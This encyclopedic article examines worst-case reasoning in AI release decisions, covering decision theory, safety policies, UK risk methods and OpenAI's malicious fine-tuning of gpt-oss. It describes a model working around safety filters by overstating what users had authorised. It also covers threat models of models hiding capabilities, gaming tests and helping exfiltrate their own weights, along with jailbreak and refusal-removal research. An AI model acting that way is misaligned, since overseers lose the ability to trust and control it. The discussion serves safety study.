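# Worst-case assumptions about deployment in AI safety decisions

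## What does it mean to judge a model by the worst case?

Before a company releases an advanced AI model, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. Many of the rules for the most capable models rest on a worst-case assumption, under which the developer judges the model as if someone will misuse it, or as if it will itself act harmfully, without asking how likely either is. The natural alternative is to judge the model by its expected behaviour, meaning what it is likely to do in ordinary use, averaged over its users and tasks. Worst-case rules appear in AI companies' published safety policies and, more recently, in laws.

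In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released one language model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the general public and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed, and only vetted people and organisations can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model, answers three questions, any of which could settle whether to release it.

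The model usually behaves fairly well. While monitoring use inside the company, Anthropic caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic saw no overtly malicious actions. At worst, the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals or takes actions its developer did not intend, as "low". It raised this rating from "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

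Someone who looked only at the behaviour figures would readily release the model, while someone who looked only at the weapons finding might never release it. The likelihood rating falls between the two, but it is a word rather than a number, so it is hard to tell how reassuring it should be. Anthropic released the model and blocked the dangerous part for most users. The argument over worst-case rules is about how much weight the weapons finding should get relative to the behaviour figures and the likelihood rating.

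### The 2023 heuristic

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) contains the clearest early statement of the worst-case approach. It offers a rule of thumb that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities "would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". Misuse here means that a person deliberately causes harm with the model's help. Extreme harm means something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a political upheaval on the scale of a war between states.

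The worst-case assumption is that the user or the model intends harm. Evaluators still have to test whether the model's abilities would be enough to cause it. A model that knows no chemistry passes the chemical weapons test however malicious its user is. But the model need not be able to do everything alone. Shevlane and colleagues expect the most dangerous cases to combine several abilities, such as planning, deception and hacking, and they point out that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing ability.

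One reason to judge a model by the worst case is that developers don't fully control which abilities it gains in training. New abilities appear as models grow, often unforeseen, so a company can end up with a model skilled at deception or weapons design without having sought that. People can then use the ability to cause harm, and so can the model itself if alignment has failed. The setting in which a company sells the model offers little protection, because a model sold to write marketing copy still has any knowledge of pathogens it gained in training. Shevlane and colleagues contrast their approach with the draft EU AI Act, which singled out "high-risk" applications, and argue that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in seemingly harmless applications.

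A footnote in the paper contains what may be the best reason of all. Causing harm on this scale is hard, the authors note, and even well-resourced terrorist groups that are determined to do it often fail. If the intention is already out there and a lack of skill is what holds it back, then a product that supplies the skill deserves attention before anyone has used it badly. (Whether it is rational to assume the worst when one could try to estimate the odds is an older problem, which belongs to decision theory.)

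According to Shevlane and colleagues, a developer who wants to deploy a model that meets the heuristic would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. The assurance should come from alignment evaluations, which test the model's inclinations. Evaluators would check whether the model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems, and whether it holds out against malicious users.

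The assurance was expected to be the harder part. A model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. A model that recognises a test could also behave well until the test ends. So in 2023, existing tests could not show with much confidence that a model met the heuristic's standard for deployment, and this remains difficult. In the September 2026 tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had examined at controlling what appears in its own written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

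### A hostile user and a hostile model

The phrase "misuse and/or misalignment" combines two different assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research strategy, separates them by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who wants help attacking a power grid. In misalignment, it is the AI, such as a system that confidently gives an answer it knows is wrong, and human checkers don't catch the error.

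If the user is the adversary, the developer can first test the model on tasks that stand in for steps towards serious harm. If the model fails them, the developer can argue that nobody can misuse it to cause that harm because it lacks the ability. If the model succeeds, the developer needs barriers, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring for suspicious use, restricting access to vetted customers and guarding the model against theft. A red team then tries to get past these barriers. Shah and colleagues give this team advantages that an outsider would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than any test can.

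Much of this does not apply if the model is the adversary. The user may be honest, so a filter for malicious requests finds none. The relevant evidence is about the model's goals and how it acts when it believes nobody is checking. Capability tests also become less reliable, since a hostile model might hide what it can do, whereas a hostile user cannot influence the developer's test scores. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. The developer first tries to train a model with the right aims, using good oversight. The developer then assumes that the training failed and treats the model as security engineers would treat an untrustworthy employee, with limited permissions and close monitoring.

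Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument as a series of claims, most of them about likelihood. It judges that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed is "very unlikely". One claim concerns the worst case, in which such misalignment does exist. The report considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's defences would then prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the estimate that the model is not hostile, and less from confidence that the defences would work if it were.

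The two versions of the September model show the same separation between misuse and misalignment. Vetting the customers of Mythos 5.1 is a sensible response to misuse, but it does nothing about misalignment, because Mythos and Fable share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Some cases fall under both suppositions. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of its weights.

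### Capability, risk and what remains after safeguards

A few terms recur in company policies and in the debate about them, and people often run them together.

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone directs or pushes it to. *Propensity* is how inclined it is to do the same thing when nobody pushes. A model that can write working code to break into a bank has that capability even if it never writes such code in a million ordinary conversations. Its propensity is how inclined it is to break into the bank's server when, for example, an accountant asks it to find a missing invoice.

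A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of the September model, with separate AI systems called classifiers as safeguards. The classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. For Fable 5, it was plainly above zero. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all the safeguards, and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. Nobody can yet turn results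 like these into a figure for the risk. Red-teaming measures how difficult it is to reach the dangerous capability, and, as Shah and colleagues concede, relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that traditional risk management distinguishes inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level after them. This distinction matters for worst-case reasoning because one can assume a malicious user at either stage. That user may be very dangerous with the bare model but much less dangerous with the finished product. People who disagree about "the worst case" are sometimes talking about different stages.

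A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is Anthropic's CB-1 level, for meaningful help with known chemical and biological weapons, which the September model had reached. A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, for example, regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges that risk thresholds are the more direct guide to what society cares about. Developers mostly use capability thresholds anyway, because AI has no accident record like aviation's from which to estimate the odds.

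A capability threshold is therefore a proxy for risk, and the two can be only loosely related. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, gives this definition only partial credit because OpenAI does not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to it. The definition also specifies the severity of harm but not its likelihood, and a risk threshold needs both.

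### Trigger and verdict

Suppose evaluators establish that a model could help a malicious user kill thousands of people. The company can treat that finding as a *trigger* for further scrutiny and stronger safeguards before it decides whether to release the model, or as a *verdict* that rules out release.

Most policies use thresholds to trigger further precautions rather than to decide outright whether a model can be deployed. The Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds as signs that a model needs "deeper inspection", and in some cases heightened safeguards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes protections that grow stricter as models approach dangerous thresholds, up to a pause in deployment. The 2023 heuristic likewise labels a model highly dangerous and then gives conditions for deploying it. When Shevlane and colleagues urge policymakers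 to make clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed, they probably mean risks that persist despite controls, since their conditions for deployment would otherwise have no use.

Critics of worst-case rules often object that one can imagine a villain for almost any useful tool, and that a society which banned tools on that basis would have very few. This is a strong objection to treating the worst case as a verdict, but it mostly doesn't apply when the worst case is only a trigger for extra testing and safeguards. Critics then have to argue that the burden of these measures outweighs their benefits. That argument has some merit. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 pass most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, which affected many harmless biologists, and admitted that its safeguards were stricter than would be ideal.

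The distinction between a trigger and a verdict blurs when a policy demands adequate safeguards and nobody has any. Until someone develops them, the trigger has the effect of a verdict. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It did not release a comparable model generally until June, when it judged its new safeguards strong enough.

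A trigger is also of little use unless people can tell what would set it off. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the next version of the model, released in November, had not reached the company's second threshold for biological and chemical weapons. But he complained that nobody had made clear which test result would count as reaching it.

### Why the form of deployment matters

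The same weights can be more or less dangerous depending on where they run and who can access them. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which also includes the interface, filters and setting. It notes that one model can be part of many systems with different risks. Shevlane and colleagues use "deployment" to mean making a model available for use, which greatly increases its exposure to the world. They recommend increasing that exposure gradually, as evidence of safety comes in.

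Companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Few people other than staff and intruders can misuse a model at that stage, but a misaligned model could still do harm, because it may be writing code that the company and its later models depend on. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested that before a developer's own engineers rely on a model, the developer should test whether it can plant subtle flaws in code. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from internal use than from external use. A rule that takes effect only at public release would come too late to prevent misalignment from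 causing harm during internal use.

When customers use a model through a company's servers, they send requests and receive answers, but the weights stay on those servers. Filters and monitoring work because every request passes through the developer's systems. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. The developer can also suspend access after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before later restoring it.

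Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. When Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model with open weights on 1 December, it advertised users' freedom to run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. These are real benefits, but the same freedom lets a hostile user train the safeguards away. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses this risk and the fact that a release cannot be undone. It argues for opening models in tiers, with each tier requiring credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks.

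Under a worst-case assumption about misuse, a developer who publishes a model's weights should judge the model as though its built-in safeguards were absent, so residual risk comes close to inherent risk. The developer can still argue that the model is safe because it is too weak to help with a weapon, since making it free to download does not by itself make it more capable. But that argument has to hold for years, during which other people will retrain the model and connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it.

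Applying one capability threshold to every form of release would be odd, then. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes thresholds for biological and cyber misuse that take the conditions of release into account. It bases them on expected harm, which requires the estimates of likelihood that a worst-case assumption leaves out.

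## Why assume the worst instead of estimating the odds?

A developer who judges a release by its expected harm has to estimate how likely the harm is. A worst-case rule skips that estimate, so it can seem to discard useful information. Its defenders reply that attackers look for the weakest point, that some harms are irreversible, that the odds may be unknown, and that a company that stands to profit from a release is a poor judge of them. These are good points, but they don't all support the same rule, and some are reasons to improve the estimates rather than abandon them.

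### Four decision rules and one model

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and can release it to everyone (full release), release it with safeguards to vetted customers (restricted release), or withhold it. In the good state of the world, the model leads to no serious harm, while in the bad state, a full release ends in catastrophe. The payoffs are in illustrative units of benefit or harm to society.

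| Option | Good state | Bad state | Expected value if the bad state has a 0.001 chance | Largest regret | Lowest expected value if the chance is 0.0001 to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −1,000 | 8.99 | 1,000 | −10.20 |
| Restricted release | +6 | −8 | 5.99 | 8 | 5.72 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

To find an option's *expected value*, the developer multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. If the bad state has a probability of 0.001, the expected value of full release is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, and that of restricted release is 5.99. Compared with restricted release, full release gains 4 units in the good state and loses 992 in the bad one, so it has the higher expected value until the probability of the bad state reaches 4/(4 + 992), or about 1 in 250.

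Under *maximin*, the developer picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Here that option is withholding, because its worst outcome is 0, which is better than −8 or −1,000. Probability doesn't affect the choice, so the developer would withhold the model even if the bad state had a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring.

Under *minimax regret*, the developer picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. Withholding a harmless model has a regret of 10 units. Restricting the model has a regret of 4 if it is harmless and 8 if it isn't. The rule therefore favors restricted release, with a maximum regret of 8, over withholding, with a maximum of 10. But the rule can behave strangely. If the law banned full release, the best payoff for a harmless model would drop to 6, and so would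 the maximum regret for withholding. The developer would then switch from restricting the model to withholding it, although neither option's payoffs had changed.

*Maxmin expected utility* suits someone who can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. (Utility is how much an outcome matters to the person choosing; here it is the payoff.) Suppose the developer knows only that the chance of the bad state lies between 0.0001 and 0.02. The developer works out each option's lowest expected value within that range and picks the option with the highest one. The lowest expected value is −10.20 for full release and 5.72 for restricted release, so the developer chooses restricted release. If the top of the range were below 0.004, the developer would choose full release instead. If the range ran from 0 to 1, the rule would be the same as maximin. Stewart (2025), in *Deep uncertainty and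 incommensurability*, lists this rule, under the name Γ-maximin, with maximin and minimax regret among the conservative rules of choice.

### Attackers don't behave like average users

Figures on ordinary use describe what typical users do, and an attacker is not typical. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests and an attacker can try 5,000 wordings. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of getting through at least once. The risk also grows with the number of users. If one user in ten million wants to build a weapon, a product with 100 million users has ten such users.

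British officials who assess national risks treat attacks differently from accidents for much the same reason. Under a Cabinet Office method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they generally include a risk in the national assessment only if evidence suggests at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. For attacks, they can instead use credible evidence that potential perpetrators have the intent and capability and that the country is vulnerable. They also assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

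This is a convincing reason not to average over users, but it is little help in estimating how many capable attackers exist, or how many of them have the materials, laboratory and patience that a weapon also requires. One could estimate the chance that a serious attacker appears, then assume that this attacker will find the weakest point. This would be an expected-value calculation with pessimistic assumptions about the safeguards.

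The argument is weaker still for misalignment. A hostile model would also look for weak points, but people mostly disagree about whether the model is hostile. Governments have evidence that some terrorist groups want to kill large numbers of people, but they have no evidence that direct about a model's aims.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer can release a withheld model next month but can't take back published weights. The value of waiting depends on what the developer might learn in the meantime. In the example, where the bad state has a probability of 0.001, a perfect test would let the developer release the model fully in the good state and withhold it in the bad one, raising the expected value from 8.99 to 9.99. The test would therefore be worth one unit, a tenth of everything the model offers, even without assuming the worst case.

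Irreversibility also matters because the developer cannot average out the result over many attempts. The philosopher Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares two series of coin flips. In one, each flip pays ten dollars for heads and nothing for tails. In the other, each flip pays four dollars either way. Nearly everyone should prefer the first over a long series, because it will almost certainly pay close to five dollars a flip on average. Reasonable people can prefer either option for a single flip, which is more like a release that could end in catastrophe.

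But delay can be irreversible too, because people may die before the model can help to find a treatment that would have saved them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) cites US guidance, in force until 2023, that allowed regulators to defer a decision while they gathered data but warned that delay has costs of its own. He adds that regulators who wait because they lack information usually can't calculate whether waiting is worthwhile, since the calculation needs the same information.

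Irreversibility is therefore a reason to release in stages, and to pause when someone could realistically learn something. This reason is strongest for open weights, but a developer who withdraws a hosted model also can't take back instructions the model has already given someone.

### A developer with a stake in the answer

In the example, a developer who puts the chance of the bad state at 0.001 will release the model fully, and one who puts it at 0.005 will restrict it. A company that stands to earn a lot from full release has a reason to settle on the lower figure, perhaps without noticing. Experience won't soon correct an estimate that is too low, because it would take about 750 comparable releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.004.

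The company's incentives can distort the decision even if its estimate is honest. Suppose it can lose at most 50 units before it goes bankrupt and other people bear the rest. Compared with restricted release, full release gains it 4 units in the good state and loses it only 42 in the bad one. The company would then prefer full release until the chance of catastrophe reached nearly 9%, about twenty times the level at which society would want it to stop.

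Under a worst-case rule, the decision doesn't depend on the company's own estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which is probably the rule's most practical advantage. The company still has discretion, because it can test half-heartedly or decide afterwards that a worrying score falls just short of the threshold. But outsiders with access to the model can at least repeat a capability test, whereas nobody can repeat the next ten years to see how often a catastrophe happens. Having someone independent estimate the likelihood would instead address the company's bias, but even an honest estimator may not know the odds, because it's possible that nobody does.

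### Rawls, Harsanyi and unknown odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as an example of uncertainty. Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and on what basis anyone could choose. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, calls this kind of uncertainty a major blind spot of the cost-benefit analysis that US regulators have used since 1981, and notes that decision science has no agreed method for dealing with uncertain catastrophes.

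The best-known philosophical defence of maximin comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic institutions of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. He argued that they would judge each arrangement by how it treats the worst-off person. He did not recommend maximin for decisions in general, and called it "a maxim, a rule of thumb" for special circumstances. As Sunstein sets them out, the circumstances have three features:

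- The chooser cannot assign probabilities, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

In the release example, these conditions count heavily against full release, provided that an extra 4 units matter little beside a possible loss of 1,000. They don't support withholding the model rather than restricting its release, because a loss of 8 is bearable and withholding would give up 6 units, which is most of what the model has to offer.

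The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions, such as never crossing a street. In his example, a New Yorker has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, which is worse than having the dull job. Maximin therefore requires the person to stay in New York, no matter how safe the plane is or how good the Chicago job is.

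Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Someone choosing between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses shows whether they think the candidate's chance of winning is above or below one half. He argued that someone who follows maximin is acting as though the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, and must justify that estimate like any other.

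The charge is unfair because the 2023 heuristic only triggers stronger controls and does not deliver a verdict. Harsanyi's traveller, following the same approach, would have the plane inspected rather than turn down the job.

Sunstein has a good answer to the argument about betting. One could also infer subjective probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. A developer forced to bet on whether a model will cause a catastrophe would come up with some figure, but might have no evidence for it. Treating every possibility as equally likely is no better. In the release example, it would make withholding the best option, but only by assuming a 50% chance of catastrophe, which nobody believes.

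But total ignorance is rare, as Sunstein accepts. Regulators can usually give a range, such as between 1% and 5%. Anyone with a range can use maxmin expected utility instead of maximin, which in the example changes the decision from withholding to restricted release.

Rawls and Harsanyi never settled their disagreement about maximin. Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is meant for large-scale questions, not for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi called this "singularly inept", because turning the doctor's choice into a national policy on scarce medical resources doesn't change the moral problem. Yet both men gave maximin some place as a rule of thumb, and Harsanyi was willing to use it as a practical approximation in areas such as tax policy.

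### Extra weight on the bad outcomes

A decision-maker can give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring all the others. Buchak proposes that a careful person give worse outcomes more weight than their probability. For an option with two outcomes, expected value is the worse payoff plus *p* times the difference between the two payoffs, where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. Buchak replaces *p* with a weight *r*(*p*). In one of her illustrations, *r*(*p*) is *p* to the power of 2.5, which gives the worst 5% of outcomes about 12% of the weight.

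With that weighting, the developer in the example would switch from full to restricted release when the chance of the bad state reached about 1 in 620, instead of 1 in 250. At 1 in 1,000, the developer would still choose full release. A fairly strong aversion to risk therefore lowers the threshold, but the choice still depends on the probability.

Buchak thinks people may take a wide range of attitudes to risk in their own lives, but should be more careful when they take risks for others. Unless we know what the others would accept, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If the back seatbelts in a carpool are broken, the driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to make them late by having the belts repaired first. She tentatively places the limit of reasonable caution near caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as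 about the better half, a limit that maximin exceeds.

Buchak was writing about climate policy and future generations, but her reasoning also applies to AI companies, whose releases expose millions of people to risks they never agreed to. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution than the claim that the odds are unknown. If so, worst-case reasoning would still have some force even if someone produced a credible estimate of the odds.

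### Gardiner's conditions and Sunstein's objection

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm. In his 2006 example, option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows anything about the probabilities, B is clearly the sensible choice. Gardiner's principle is that one should take precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

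The principle is hard to disagree with, but critics say this is because it is nearly trivial. Of course people should remove an unknown chance of disaster if that means giving up almost nothing they care about, but real decisions are seldom like that. Sunstein points out that if we eliminated the worst cases associated with AI, we would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, two earlier candidates for this treatment, now look like badly dated examples. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a different objection, that no single principle captures what careful people do, and offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation as a better guide.

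A more damaging objection is that precautions have worst cases too. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* argues that because every option carries risks, consistently trying to avoid them all would rule out every option, including doing nothing. The release example leaves out this problem by giving withholding a payoff of zero in both states. Suppose instead that in the bad state criminals attack hospitals with another company's model, and the defenders badly need the one the developer withheld. If withholding then has a payoff of −50, maximin favours restricted release, whose worst outcome is −8. The developer's decision under maximin therefore depends on whether anyone has considered how withholding could go wrong.

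This is a serious objection to any rule that treats refusing to release a model as automatically safe. But decision-makers can often compare how severe the worst cases are, and what they would lose by avoiding each, without knowing how likely they are. Sunstein himself recommends such a comparison. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not cause very large losses. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but by 2024 he was prepared to accept strong measures against unknown chances of catastrophe, including from AI, if waiting for more evidence would be imprudent. He accepted that this might lead to too many precautions, writing "well, so be it".

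Whether a worst-case rule for AI passes this test depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Extra testing and restricted access might pass, but a long ban on a useful model would be much less likely to.

### How bad must a worst case be before it counts?

One can always imagine a worse scenario, so a usable rule has to exclude some. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle, observes that scholars of the subject seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm and not "a far-fetched fantasy". They find it harder to say which scenarios count as realistic.

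For each risk in the National Risk Register, the public version of the UK government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", defined as the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the current scenario for a future pandemic, up to half the population falls ill. Officials then estimate how likely the scenario is, and they give this one a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. The government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, stresses that such scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

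The method therefore uses likelihood twice, first to exclude the extremes and then to rank what remains. That makes it much less open to Harsanyi's objection than maximin is, but a fixed cut-off applies regardless of how large the loss is. The Cabinet Office's floor is 1 in 100,000. In the release example, a loss of 1,000 at those odds lowers the expected value of full release by only 0.01, so the developer can safely ignore it. A loss of a million at the same odds would lower it by 10, cancelling the model's whole benefit. A floor that makes sense for floods and power cuts could therefore exclude the AI outcomes that worry people most.

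The alternative test for attacks, which assesses intent, capability and vulnerability separately, suits AI misuse better than misalignment. A model that gives a would-be attacker a missing skill increases that attacker's capability. With misalignment, there may be no evidence of intent, and evaluators would have to fall back on likelihood or on tests of how the model behaves. The Register doesn't resolve this problem. The UK government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, which it assesses separately from sudden emergencies, although it also considers how AI could make cyber attacks easier.

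The pandemic also showed that officials can choose the wrong worst case. In 2019, Britain's scenario for pandemic influenza assumed 820,000 deaths, while its scenario for any other emerging infectious disease assumed 200. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that officials had relied too heavily on influenza and should have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic. It recommended planning for several scenarios, "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case", and giving likelihood less weight. The former head of the unit responsible for the assessments told the Inquiry that the unit didn't have the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. AI evaluators also have limited capacity, and a company that tests thoroughly for one kind of weapon may miss another way to cause as many deaths.

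The influenza scenario also left out most of what a government might do to stop the disease. That was reasonable for measuring inherent risk, but planners came to treat the deaths as inevitable and prepared to cope with them instead of preventing them. Knowing the worst case didn't guarantee a quick response either. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four governments in the UK knew that up to 80% of the population could become infected in the reasonable worst case, but February 2020 was still "a lost month". A worst-case scenario for an AI model could fail in the same way unless the developer decides beforehand which findings will lead to which safeguards.

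## How do evaluators find out what a model could do at worst?

A company can decide in advance which findings will trigger which safeguards. Evaluators produce the findings by trying to bring out a model's full ability, which they call *elicitation*. If they do it badly, a dangerous model can look harmless.

### From a threat to a test score

Evaluators start with a threat scenario, which sets out who the attacker is, what they want and what they already have. They need different tests for a person with no laboratory training who wants to make a known biological weapon than for professional hackers who want to work faster. For the untrained person, evaluators care most about *uplift*, which is how much the model improves the person's chance of completing the task compared with the tools they had before.

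Evaluators then turn the scenario into harmless tasks that resemble its difficult steps, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. They use substitutes because they can't ask a model to help build a weapon and see whether it works.

Next, evaluators remove the model's refusals, because a model that declines to answer scores zero regardless of what it knows. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with and without their safeguards. Removing the safeguards substantially increased dangerous capabilities, and the increase was greater in larger models. A test that leaves refusals in place therefore underestimates the largest models' capabilities the most.

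The model also needs tools and computing power. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common techniques, including giving the model internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies criticise each other's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would. Not every attacker can use all of them, so AISI also uses these experiments to work out what attackers with different skills and budgets could get from a model.

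A score means little by itself, so evaluators compare it with the scores of human experts and other models. Finally, they allow for what they may have missed, for instance by assuming a stronger attacker than they expect or by setting a warning threshold below the score that would worry them.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the version the developer publishes, but an attacker can retrain it. The researchers therefore retrained the model themselves, which they called malicious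 fine-tuning.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To play this attacker, they used OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model learns from rewards. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and it stopped refusing almost entirely without losing its general abilities.

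For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, and gave it expert data. The data included laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for the trained model to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

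The most important comparison was with o3, a closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too. The researchers also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from other companies.

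OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the main results alongside the scores of human experts.

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in published lab protocols | 42% for the median expert; 54% on a stricter baseline | Every model below both |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Every model below |
| Obscure practical knowledge of biology | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' consensus | Every model between the two |
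| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Every model above |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None | Retrained gpt-oss 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | None | 0% for every model without hints |

In biology, Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

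The cybersecurity training helped very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up on promising approaches too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded attacker could perhaps afford that when searching published code for flaws, but needing so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

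OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this retraining. The researchers also considered *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what exists without it. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available to attackers but would not significantly advance them. They said these findings contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* no longer mentions the decision and describes the net new harm as "limited".

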